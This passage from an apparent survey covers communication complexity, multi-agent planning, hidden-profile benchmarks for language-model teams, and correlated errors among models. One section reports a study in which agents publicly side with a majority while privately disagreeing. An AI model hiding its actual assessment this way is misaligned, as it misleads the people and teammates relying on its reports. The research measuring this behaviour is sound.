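The length doesn't depend on the number of observations, but the constants are large. For the file example with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 5,100 bits per agent even with the better of the paper's two constants, although one bit each is enough. An agent could name its observation in fewer bits than that unless it had more than $2^{5100}$ possible observations, and no computer could process the table of probabilities and rewards for so many. So wherever the algorithm can run, the agents get a stronger guarantee by reporting what they saw. The algorithm may stop much sooner than the bound suggests, as it does in the file example, but it still needs the whole table, which nobody could write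 down when the observations are long documents.

### Why perfect decisions need long messages

Bedaywi and colleagues prove that no efficient method for reaching perfect decisions can avoid the exponential growth unless P = NP. If P = NP, computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which few computer scientists believe.

The proof uses graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by links, and a colouring gives each point a colour so that linked points have different colours. In the corresponding game, the agents receive either the same point or two linked points, and the third party has to say which. If the agents know a colouring with 16 colours, agent 1 can send the colour of its point in four bits, and agent 2 can send one bit to say whether its own point has that colour. The third party is then always right, so $CC$ is at most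 5.

Conversely, every perfect protocol of $k$ bits yields a colouring with at most $2^k$ colours. The colour of a point is the sequence of messages that the agents would exchange if both held that point. Suppose two linked points, $x$ and $y$, had the same colour. If agent 1 held $x$ and agent 2 held $y$, each would send the same bits at every turn as when both held $x$, so the third party would wrongly answer "same".

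Marcin Wrochna and Stanislav Živný proved that finding a colouring with up to 12,869 colours is NP-hard, even for graphs that can be coloured with 16. So if five bits are enough for a perfect decision, finding a perfect protocol that uses 13 bits can still be NP-hard. The same calculation gives 29 bits when six are enough and 60 when seven are.

Bedaywi and colleagues describe the exponential bound as tight up to a constant, but their lower bound is for perfect decisions, while their protocol only comes within $\delta$ of the target. If a graph has a million equally likely pairs, a protocol that gets one of them wrong loses only a millionth of the expected reward. Efficient methods might therefore find much shorter protocols for nearly perfect decisions. The lower bound also requires correlated observations, and the paper suggests that a similar result for independent ones would be extremely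 difficult to prove.

### How much agreement earns

Bedaywi and colleagues also examine agents that keep announcing the action they currently think best until they agree. They call an agreement lasting if, given the conversation so far, every agent would name the same action no matter what it had observed, in which case further announcements convey no information.

Such an agreement can come at once and be worth very little. Suppose two agents each receive a number from 0 to 15, with all pairs equally likely, and the third party has to name the remainder when their sum is divided by 16. A right answer earns slightly less than 1, except that 0, when right, earns exactly 1. Whatever number an agent holds, all 16 answers are equally likely from its point of view, so both agents name 0 for the small bonus and never change their minds. They earn 1/16. If they sent their numbers in four bits each,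 they would earn almost 1. (The two matching coins are the same game with two numbers instead of 16.)

Lasting agreement can't do much worse than this. If rewards are never negative, two agents in lasting agreement earn at least $\alpha\,2^{-CC_\alpha/2}$, which is 1/16 of the target $\alpha$ when $CC_\alpha$ is eight bits. For $N$ agents the exponent is $-CC_\alpha(N-1)/N$, so with four agents and the same eight bits the guarantee falls to 1/64 of the target.

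Lasting agreement can also take many rounds to reach. Suppose the file in the earlier example has 1,000 versions and both agents hold copies near version 500. An agent would think "same" more likely if it held the first or last version, and "different" more likely if it held any other. Both agents therefore say "different" and agree in the first round. But each has now learned that the other does not hold version 1 or 1,000. Versions 2 and 999 become the new ends, and an agent holding one of them would now say "same". The agents rule out two more versions in every round and take about 500 rounds to reach the middle. In general, the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of observations, even though two bits are always enough for a perfect decision.

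### When agreement leads to good decisions

If the agents' facts are substitutes on every rectangle, agents who nearly agree are also close to the full-information benchmark, and Frongillo and colleagues prove how close. Let $a$ and $b$ be the agents' two estimates and $p$ the estimate they would make if they pooled their facts.

$$\text{If } \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[(a-b)^2] \le \varepsilon, \text{ then } \mathbb{E}[(a-p)^2] \le 10\,\varepsilon^{1/3}.$$

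The proof divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If the agents nearly agree, their estimates usually fall into the same interval, so agent 2 learns little from hearing which interval agent 1's estimate is in. Someone who knew only that interval would change their estimate only a little on learning the rest of agent 1's facts, because the new estimate would still be in the interval. If facts are substitutes, learning the rest of agent 1's facts would on average change agent 2's estimate no more than that, so agent 2's estimate is already close to the pooled one.

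The guarantee is weak unless the agents agree very closely. For a typical error of 0.1, $\varepsilon$ has to be $10^{-9}$, so the two estimates typically differ by about 0.00006. But if the facts fail to be substitutes by a margin of at most $\eta$, averaged over the rectangles, the bound rises only by $\eta$. Under this condition, agents that have come close to each other also cannot later drift far apart.

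*Collaborative Prediction* uses a weaker condition, called weak learnability. If some model that uses all the agents' facts predicts better than a constant guess, then at least one agent must have a model that uses only its own facts and also beats a constant guess, if only slightly. The example of the two coins does not meet this condition.

Linear models pass this test. Suppose one agent knows the size of a house and the other knows its location. The pooled model predicts the price by adding a number for size to a number for location. If the sum rises and falls with the price, at least one of the two numbers must too, and the agent that knows that number can predict the price better than a constant guess would.

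The protocol is a stricter version of the one in which a model and a doctor discuss a new case every day. Each agent corrects its predictions until no model of its own facts could improve them, even on only the cases where the agents announced a particular pair of numbers. Weak learnability then implies that no model of the pooled facts in the chosen class could do better either. With linear models, the agents end up at least as accurate as the best linear model of everything they know, without showing each other their facts.

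That benchmark can be low. For the two coins, the best linear model of the pooled facts always predicts 1/2, so agents that predict 1/2 every day meet it. The condition is also necessary for this kind of argument, because when it fails, there are cases in which neither agent can improve its predictions alone but a model of the pooled facts could. The agents also need the conversation, even with linear models. In one of the paper's examples, no way of combining the two agents' separate best predictions matches the best prediction from the pooled facts.

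Bedaywi and colleagues show that weak learnability, stated for decisions, implies low communication complexity. Suppose that whenever no fixed action earns more than 0.9, at least one agent could use its own observation to earn 0.05 more than the best fixed action. If both agents name their best action in every round, each round adds at least 0.05 to the expected reward until it reaches 0.9, which takes at most 18 rounds. With four actions, the agents send four bits per round, so $CC_{0.9}$ is at most 72 however many observations there are. The converse is false, because the two coins have a $CC$ of 2 but are not weakly learnable. Low $CC$ is therefore a weaker requirement than weak learnability, but agents that learn from examples do not need the table of probabilities and rewards that the grouping procedure requires.

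### Plans of many steps

The team acts only once in the communication game, but in most tasks each action changes the situation and what the agents will observe next. The standard model for such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At every step, each agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. The actions and the current state determine a shared reward and the probabilities of the next state. A plan specifies what each agent does after every sequence of observations it might have received.

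The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two possible observations and two actions per step, an agent has 64 plans for a two-step task, 16,384 for three steps and over a billion for four. Two agents have about $10^{18}$ pairs of plans for a four-step task.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013, first presented in 2000) determined how hard it is to decide whether any joint plan reaches a given expected reward, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*.

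| Who acts | Complexity for a limited number of steps |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state of the world | P-complete (solvable in polynomial time) |
| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents that each see their own part | NEXP-complete |

The NEXP-complete case provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. Bernstein and colleagues expect any exact algorithm to need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

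The proof starts from a puzzle about covering a square grid with a few types of tile, under rules about which types may be next to each other. The grid's size is given as a number, so a short description can specify an enormous grid. A grid with about a million rows and a million columns has a trillion cells, but 20 bits are enough to specify a row and another 20 to specify a column. In the corresponding task, each agent learns the position of one cell, bit by bit, which takes 80 steps in total for this grid. Each agent then names a tile for its cell without knowing which cell the other has. The team loses a point if both have the same cell and name different tiles, if their cells are neighbours and the tiles do not fit, or if an agent has the corner cell and names the wrong starting tile. The agents can be sure of losing no points only if they both follow the same correct tiling of the whole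 grid, so finding a perfect plan is as hard as solving the puzzle. If they could tell each other their cells, they would only have to choose two tiles that fit.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the increase in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state. A single agent can summarise everything it has seen as one set of probabilities for the states of the world, and plan from those probabilities. Two agents with different observations have different probabilities, and what each should do depends on what the other might have seen.

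Free communication removes this obstacle, which explains the drop from NEXP to PSPACE that Pynadath and Tambe found. They assume that messages arrive immediately and without errors, and that every agent remembers all of them. If each agent reports its observation at every step, all of them have the same history, and the team can plan as if it were a single agent that sees part of the state. Communication can help even more when the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. Bernstein and colleagues show that without communication, the problem is still NEXP-complete for three such agents. If they shared all their observations, they would know the state at every step and could plan in polynomial time.

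When sending messages uses resources, reporting everything may be wasteful. Pynadath and Tambe derived a test for when a message is worth sending and found that STEAM, an existing system for coordinating teams of agents, sent unnecessary messages in a significant range of settings.

Most practical methods for agents that cannot share everything find the best plan for one agent at a time while holding the other agents' plans fixed, and stop when no agent can improve alone. This may leave the team with a poor plan. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives an example with two agents and two actions each. The team earns 2 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second, and −10 if they choose differently. Suppose both start out choosing the first action 90% of the time. For agent 1, the first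 action then has an expected reward of 0.8 and the second −8.4, so agent 1 settles on the first. Agent 2 does the same, and the team earns 2 when it could earn 6.

Sinha and colleagues avoid this by giving high rewards extra weight at the start. If agent 1 maximises the average of $e^r$ instead of the average reward $r$, the second action scores about 40 and the first about 7. Agent 1 switches, agent 2 follows, and they reach 6. The algorithm gradually removes the extra weight until it is maximising the ordinary expected reward. It also changes plans only partly at each step, so that it doesn't abandon possibilities too early, and limits each agent to a fixed number of memory states. It runs in polynomial time and comes close to the best known results on several standard test problems, and it does better when the agents have more memory. In general, it guarantees only a plan that no agent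 can improve alone. Finding a plan that is provably close to the best is also NEXP-hard, so near-optimal scores on test problems do not mean the algorithm will find a near-optimal plan for every task.

Many high-level robotics problems are easier to plan for because actions and observations are predictable and the main uncertainty is about the starting situation. For such problems, *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) adapts the method of improving one agent's plan at a time and produces a solver that is practical even when the problems are large.

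## Teams of language models that each hold part of the facts

Communication protocols with guarantees need either a table of every possible observation or many past cases with known outcomes. A team of language models working on a contract dispute or a diagnosis usually has neither. Each model has only some of the facts and has to judge from the conversation which of them the others lack. Since the 1980s, social psychologists have run experiments on how groups of people handle this problem, and researchers now run the same kind of experiment on language models.

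### Shared facts that point the wrong way

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile design in 1985. The experimenter gives some facts about a decision to everyone in the group and each of the other facts to only one member. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining unshared facts. Members do not know which of their facts the others have. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 25 years of these experiments and found that groups discussed shared facts much more than unshared ones and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

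*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate. They can cross a bridge to West City, take a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four know that hotels in West City are ready, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, that the school on North Hill lacks privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the trails there. Each agent also has one fact of its own.

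| Agent | Unshared fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which cars can still reach by the driveway. By itself, a truck on its way to a tunnel is no reason to avoid the tunnel, and agent 4 does not know where the truck is. Because the agents must combine their facts to rule out the wrong options, four agents that exchanged only their opinions could immediately agree on a wrong destination.

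Li and colleagues gave this task and two similar ones to 24 groups of four people and to teams of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Before talking, 12.5% of the people chose correctly. After a 15-minute chat, 38.5% did, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion, 23.3% after it, and 73.3% when given all the facts from the start. Discussion therefore closed over half of the gap for people but less than a third of it for GPT-4.1, even though the model did better than people when it had all the facts.

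### What HiddenBench found

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the 65 tasks. From its 200 candidates, Li and colleagues kept the 57 in which single GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. They added three tasks of their own and five from studies of people. The selection guarantees a large gap between the two accuracy rates before any discussion, at least for GPT-4.1. The benchmark measures how much of that gap discussion closes.

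Discussion did little to make up for dividing the facts among agents. Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, while agents with divided facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. The best team, copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% with full information. GPT-5 Nano (August 2025) gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting ended 75 percentage points below its full-information score. A model's accuracy when working alone poorly predicted how well its copies worked together.

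Longer conversations did not solve the problem. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds of discussion, and its score fell to 13.3% with 20 rounds. Agents asked to be cooperative still scored only 20% to 24%. Telling them that their information differed raised the score to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. The standard instructions also asked them to keep each message to one or two sentences, which may have limited how much they shared.

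Larger teams generally did worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in teams of three but by only 0.6 in teams of seven, which ended at 2.3%. The decline was uneven, and there were only five tasks for each team size above four. Part of the decline is expected because the tasks require every fact that only one agent holds, and a larger team has more of these facts to mention. If each agent independently mentions its fact with probability 0.8, a team of three mentions all its facts 51% of the time and a team of seven does so 21% of the time.

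Li and colleagues also told some agents to argue against the others. With one such agent in a team of four, GPT-4.1's score rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. A dissenter seems to help a team that would otherwise agree too early, but disrupt one that already shares its facts well.

Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents failed to share their facts or failed to combine them. In one version, every agent's first message automatically contained everything it knew. In another, a secretary summarised what the agents had disclosed so far. A third version began with two rounds in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted.

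| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could clearly combine the facts on these tasks once they had them. But the low starting figure of 3.7% probably exaggerates the 89-point gain from forced disclosure. In the test of group size, GPT-4.1 averaged 32.1% on 58 tasks with four agents, so a typical gain may be nearer 60 points.

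The two-stage procedure also suits how the tasks were built. GPT-4.1 wrote them and was told to include unshared facts that count against the tempting wrong option. An agent that has to say why the leading option might be wrong will therefore tend to mention its unshared fact. In a real decision, the missing fact might just as well support the leading option.

### Agents that keep their disagreement to themselves

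Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked each agent for its answer twice in every round, once to share with the team and once with a promise that no one would see it. The two answers often differed. Mansuri and colleagues compare them to measure how often an agent publicly sides with a majority that it disagrees with in private, though they do not claim that the private answer is what a model "believes".

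They call this frequency $c$. An agent that sides with the majority in public also adopts its answer in private with probability $a$. The third quantity, $\gamma$, is the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents from the wrong answer to the right one. When nearly everyone is wrong, the number of agents that are right is multiplied in each round by

$$1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

The term $ca$ counts the agents that give in, and $(1-c)\gamma$ is what the team gains from those that speak up. The correct minority grows only if

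$$c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

For example, if $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the minority grows when agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If $a$ is 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models in August and September 2026. On HiddenBench and on a set of medical cases, teams gained less from discussion the further $c$ was above this limit. On a third benchmark, which splits up the steps of multi-step questions, they found no clear relation. Asking agents to answer honestly reduced $c$, and asking them to value cohesion raised it. Making agents always hide their disagreement almost eliminated the gain from discussion. Making them always state it increased the gain for only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), because the other three already gave the same answer in public and in private.

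Models that reason at length before answering hid their disagreement less often but adopted the majority's answer more quickly. They gained more from discussion when their reasoning was switched off. They also tended to share the facts that supported their own answer. Teams of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, more often shared enough facts to settle the question. None of these agents had anything to gain by withholding facts, as agents with different owners might.

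The formula tracks only the agents' opinions, and it underestimates how often a team recovers from a wrong majority. The unexpected recoveries happened when agents revealed facts they had not yet shared, which again suggests that facts matter more to a team than votes do.

### Newer models and better procedures

Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model from 2026, does much better on HiddenBench. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, ran teams of four copies under several procedures and expressed the cost of each as the number of independent agents that the same tokens would pay for. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

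| What the agents exchange | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages on a common board | 36.9% | 8.6 |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 |
| Messages with every agent's facts attached | 88.1% | 7.9 |
| Only their own unshared facts | 95.9% | 6.2 |

A single agent with all the facts and an equal budget scored 94.2%, so working as a team did not lower the score of the agents that forwarded only facts. Attaching everyone's facts to the messages worked less well because the messages also contained arguments, some of which misled even agents that had every fact. The forwarding procedure requires someone to first separate the unshared facts from the shared ones, which agents in the original design cannot do.

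He and colleagues also let each agent read only one message but allowed it to transfer that right to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough reading rights to see every fact, and average accuracy rose from 49.6% to 67.7%. However, the teams used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, with about two thirds of the tokens going to negotiating and waiting. When the experimenters chose this central agent themselves, accuracy was 86.3% with about half as many tokens. Four of the five other models they tried never produced a central agent.

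*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller to direct the agents' conversation. After every message, each agent reports its probabilities for the options. The controller checks how uncertain the agents are, how much they disagree, and whether the last message contained a new fact. It then asks an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or contribute if it has said little. Challenges and requests for explanation go to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average. Requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least.

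Babu and colleagues tested 12 models on HiddenBench, from small Qwen3 models (2025) to DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026). On average, teams that spoke in a fixed order were right 26% of the time, and teams with a controller that followed simple rules were right 83% of the time. Agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them were right about 70% of the time, and the controlled teams beat them with 11 of the 12 models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fixed-order teams were right 43.1% of the time, controlled teams 100%, and agents with all the facts 95.4%. The controlled teams may have done better than agents with all the facts because these models sometimes overlook a fact in a list, and a conversation that brings up one fact at a time may help them notice it. An ideal decision maker with all the facts would do at least as well as any team.

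Before each step, the system tries out all the possible requests and compares the results, so it generates several messages for every one it keeps. The accuracy figures don't reflect this extra work. The system's statistical guarantee covers only how well a request scores on the controller's own measure of progress, not the final answer.

Communication is harder when agents cannot write to each other. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) had teams of three defuse a simulated bomb. One agent sees the bomb but cannot hear, another has the manual but can only gesture, and the third can cut the wires but cannot see. The success rates of seven models from 2026 ranged from 20% (Qwen-3.8-Flash) to 86% (Gemini-3.8-Flash). GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90% of the puzzles when working alone with all the information, but only 41% as a team of three. Language models analysed the 771 failures, with humans reviewing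 disputed cases, and attributed about 60% to communication. In two thirds of the failures, an agent relied on a teammate to perceive or do something the teammate could not, for example by naming a colour to the agent that cannot see. Qwen-3.8-Flash's success rate rose from 20.4% to 59.7% when it could reason without limit. The test did not include the most capable models of the time.

### Facts buried in documents

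A HiddenBench agent receives its facts as short sentences, but in most real work, somebody first has to find them. Park and colleagues compared the two situations in TeamGym, whose tasks come from 12 collections of documents. For example, to work out a payroll tax, one team needs to know George's payment of $5,012. An agent receives either this fact or a longer excerpt that contains it. Teams lost 22.9 percentage points when the facts were divided among the agents and another 19.9 when the agents received excerpts instead, though a single model reading the same excerpts would probably lose some points too.

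Messages from agents without relevant facts can make a team much less accurate. In 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues gave one agent all but one of the necessary facts, gave another agent the last one, and gave the remaining agents only documents without relevant facts. A final decision maker read a message from every agent and was right 21.2% of the time. When they deleted the messages of the agents without relevant facts, left the others unchanged, and had the model decide again, it was right 68.9% of the time. When the agents without relevant facts had no documents at all, deleting their messages made almost no difference (69.9% before and 68.9% after).

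These results combine two Qwen3 models from April 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2026. They do not show whether the extra messages were misleading or just long. A real team could not copy the remedy directly, because it relied on Park and colleagues knowing which agents had the relevant facts.

A coordinator that asks for specific facts can also miss relevant ones. In the financial tasks, teams whose members spoke in turn did better than teams with a coordinator that questioned one member at a time. The difference was 17.8 points when each member had one fact and 31.4 when one member had all but one. The coordinator's questions were too narrow, and a member with several relevant facts reported only the one it was asked about. When Park and colleagues replaced the questions with "It is your turn to contribute", the coordinator no longer did worse when one member had most of the facts. Allowing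 longer messages also helped. On two collections of legal documents, raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but a limit of 256 brought no further gain.

Park and colleagues also trained teams of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from September 2024, with a reward that depended only on the quality of the final decision.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
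|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | Commercial contracts | 12.0% | 22.4% |
| Commercial contracts | Merger agreements | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Financial tasks, mostly in small teams | Financial tasks, teams of four | 25.5% | 40.8% |

The coordinator trained on contracts learned to question every member and still did so on merger agreements, but the decisions there hardly improved. On the financial tasks with teams of four, more members spoke after training and the decisions were better, yet the share of necessary facts they disclosed did not clearly rise. He and colleagues (2026) report better transfer with Qwen3.5-9B. Their teams trained on messages that had passed an automatic check, such as whether an agent's first message included all its unshared facts, and the improvement carried over to HiddenBench. But their training tasks had the same format as HiddenBench, so the difference between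 training and test tasks was much smaller than between commercial contracts and merger agreements.

### When combining the facts is the hard part

The agents in HiddenBench have little to work out once they know all the facts. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of 2 to 100 agents 30 computing problems, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, and split the data evenly among the agents. DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) succeeded 36.9% of the time on average, GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025) 16.9%, and Qwen3-Next-80B (September 2025) 8.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100. With 50 or more agents, it never solved the problems in which every agent may need data from every other agent.

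Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information well but fail to combine it. This seems to contradict HiddenBench, where sharing was the weak point. Liu and colleagues' error count only partly supports their conclusion. In 86 of 301 runs, agents had all the data and still computed the wrong answer. But in 112 runs, agents answered before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent answered after contacting 28 of 100 agents. In teams of 100, DeepSeek-V3.1 agents sent only about one message for every seven possible pairs of sender and receiver, so many agents cannot have had the data they needed.

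Both kinds of failure therefore occur, and which one matters more depends on the task. Forcing agents to share their facts nearly solves a problem that takes one step of elimination, but it would help much less with sorting a list spread over 100 agents, where every agent also has to produce the whole sorted list.

### Could the agents share everything?

Agents that are bad at choosing what to share could instead paste everything they have into one context, the text a model reads before it answers. Good's theorem seems to support this, since free information cannot hurt an ideal decision maker. It works well for small tasks, such as those in HiddenBench, which contain about a dozen short facts each. A team that debates those facts for 15 rounds uses more compute and makes a worse decision than if it had put them all in one context.

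Irrelevant material is one reason for caution. Good's theorem assumes that a decision maker can ignore what it learns, but the tax problems in TeamGym suggest that language models cannot always do this. Extra messages lowered performance from about 69% to 21%, whereas an ideal reader's performance would not have dropped.

Long inputs can make an agent less accurate even when all of the material is relevant. In *Silo-Bench*, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data solved 96.7% of the simplest problems when there was as much data as two agents would hold, but only 20.0% when there was as much as 100 would hold. Teams that divided the data did worse than the single agent at every size, solving 82.0% with two agents and 10.0% with 100. But a team can do better when the material is too long for any one agent to read. He and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on a document collection of that length.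 When three agents split the documents and a fourth combined their findings, the team was right 93.0% of the time. When independent agents used the same number of tokens, at least one of them was right only about 17% of the time. A team that had to organise its own reading was right 20.0% of the time, because its members kept opening the same documents.

Sharing everything also takes more communication than asking for what is needed. Suppose one agent has a manual with 1,024 yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry they need. If the first agent doesn't know which entry that is, it has to send all 1,024 bits. If the second agent first names the entry, which takes 10 bits, the first can answer with one bit. Chu and Shen (2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-27B (2026) in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. With messages limited to 64 tokens and manuals of 16 or 64 entries, the team was right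 in all 100 cases when it asked first, and in 74 when the manual's owner sent as much as it could without being asked. Asking first had no advantage when a compact code let the whole manual fit within the limit.

With 1,024 entries in compact code, the whole manual fitted into 256 tokens, but the model that read it gave the right answer in only 22 of 25 cases. It needed a much higher limit on reasoning to get all 25 right. Asking first had achieved the same result with 64 tokens. But asking works only if the agents pass the question on, and Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, failed to do so in 32 of 50 cases. A precise question also helps only if the agent has identified what information it lacks, which the coordinators in TeamGym's financial tasks had not. A general invitation to contribute worked better in those tasks.

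Privacy can rule out full sharing. Two hospitals may not be allowed to show each other their patients' records, and a company will not want to show its contracts to a supplier's agent. The agents could exchange estimates instead, but Chu and Shen found that this works only for some tasks. In one task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered, another knew what the product could do, and they had to tell whether the two matched. Pooling their estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while pooling the facts gave it in all 60. In another task, three agents had independent sensor readings about the same machine, and their estimates contained everything the decision required.

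Agents that combine their estimates must not count shared evidence twice. Suppose an inspection that two agents both know about puts the odds of a fault at 4 to 1, and each agent also has a sensor that is right 70% of the time and indicates a fault. Each agent's own odds are 4 × 7/3, or about 9.33 to 1. Multiplying the two agents' odds gives about 87 to 1, but this counts the inspection twice, so we divide by 4 to get the correct odds of about 22 to 1. Anyone who knows the inspection result and the sensors' accuracy can work out both readings from the agents' estimates, so sharing estimates instead of facts hides very little here. An estimate keeps an agent's facts private only if many different sets of facts would have led to the same number.

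## Teams of agents trained on different data and by different methods

The members of a HiddenBench team were copies of one model, so they differed only in the facts they held. Agents trained on different data or by different methods may also hold different beliefs about the same facts. Given the same X-ray, a model trained on one hospital's records may estimate a 10% chance of a fracture, while a model trained on another's may estimate 30%. Such agents lack a common prior and may never agree, even after exchanging estimates. They may also represent the same facts differently. If one agent gives the row of a map square first and the other gives the column first, "a wall at (1, 3)" refers to two different squares. Finally, they may make different errors.

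Agents with different beliefs and representations find it harder to combine what they know, but doing so is more worthwhile when they also make different errors, because errors in different directions cancel out.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agents that combine their estimates can avoid counting shared evidence twice if they know which evidence they share. Language models share a lot of training text, but nobody can list which parts of it led to a particular estimate, so the overlap shows up only as a correlation between their errors.

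Suppose two agents make unbiased estimates, each with an error variance (average squared error) of 1. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 2\rho}{4}.$$

If two agents' estimates each have an error variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.5 when the errors are independent, but 0.9 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Agents that assume independence would therefore be far too confident in their average. For $n$ agents the variance is $\rho + (1-\rho)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. Adding agents therefore hardly helps when the correlation is 0.8, since ten agents only reduce the variance to 0.82 and it stays above 0.8 however many are added.

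Adding a less accurate second agent may not improve the team's estimate. Suppose the first agent's error variance is 1 and the second's is 4. If their errors are independent, the best weighting (80% to 20%) reduces the variance from 1 to 0.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the second agent is zero, and a plain average raises the variance to 1.75.

### How often language models make the same errors

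*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

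*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of models and $\rho$ is the average correlation, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar data sets, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

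Forecasts show an even higher correlation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions about events with known outcomes, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Errors can be correlated without any forecaster having made a mistake. For example, two forecasters that both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always have identical errors. But the correlation limits the benefit of averaging, whatever its cause. By the same formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

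Better voting rules cannot do much about errors that every agent makes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found 17 of 330 mathematics problems that none of them solved. Any rule that picks one of the models' answers must fail on those problems too. The number of questions that every model gets wrong depends on the question format. In a set of multiple-choice science questions, there were none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options, there were 10 out of 79.

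Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. Models 1 and 2 err independently, and model 3 errs exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong. Every pair is uncorrelated, but all three fail on a quarter of the questions. If model 3 instead errs exactly when only one of the other two does, every pair is still uncorrelated, but the three never fail together.

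Chen's limit applies to choosing among the members' answers. A group that pools facts, as in a hidden-profile task, can reach an answer that none of its members started with.

### When a mixed team does better

Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation, but this may not reduce shared errors by much. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

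$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports the same drop in correlation when 15 open-weight models were paired across families instead of within them. Simple classifiers read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

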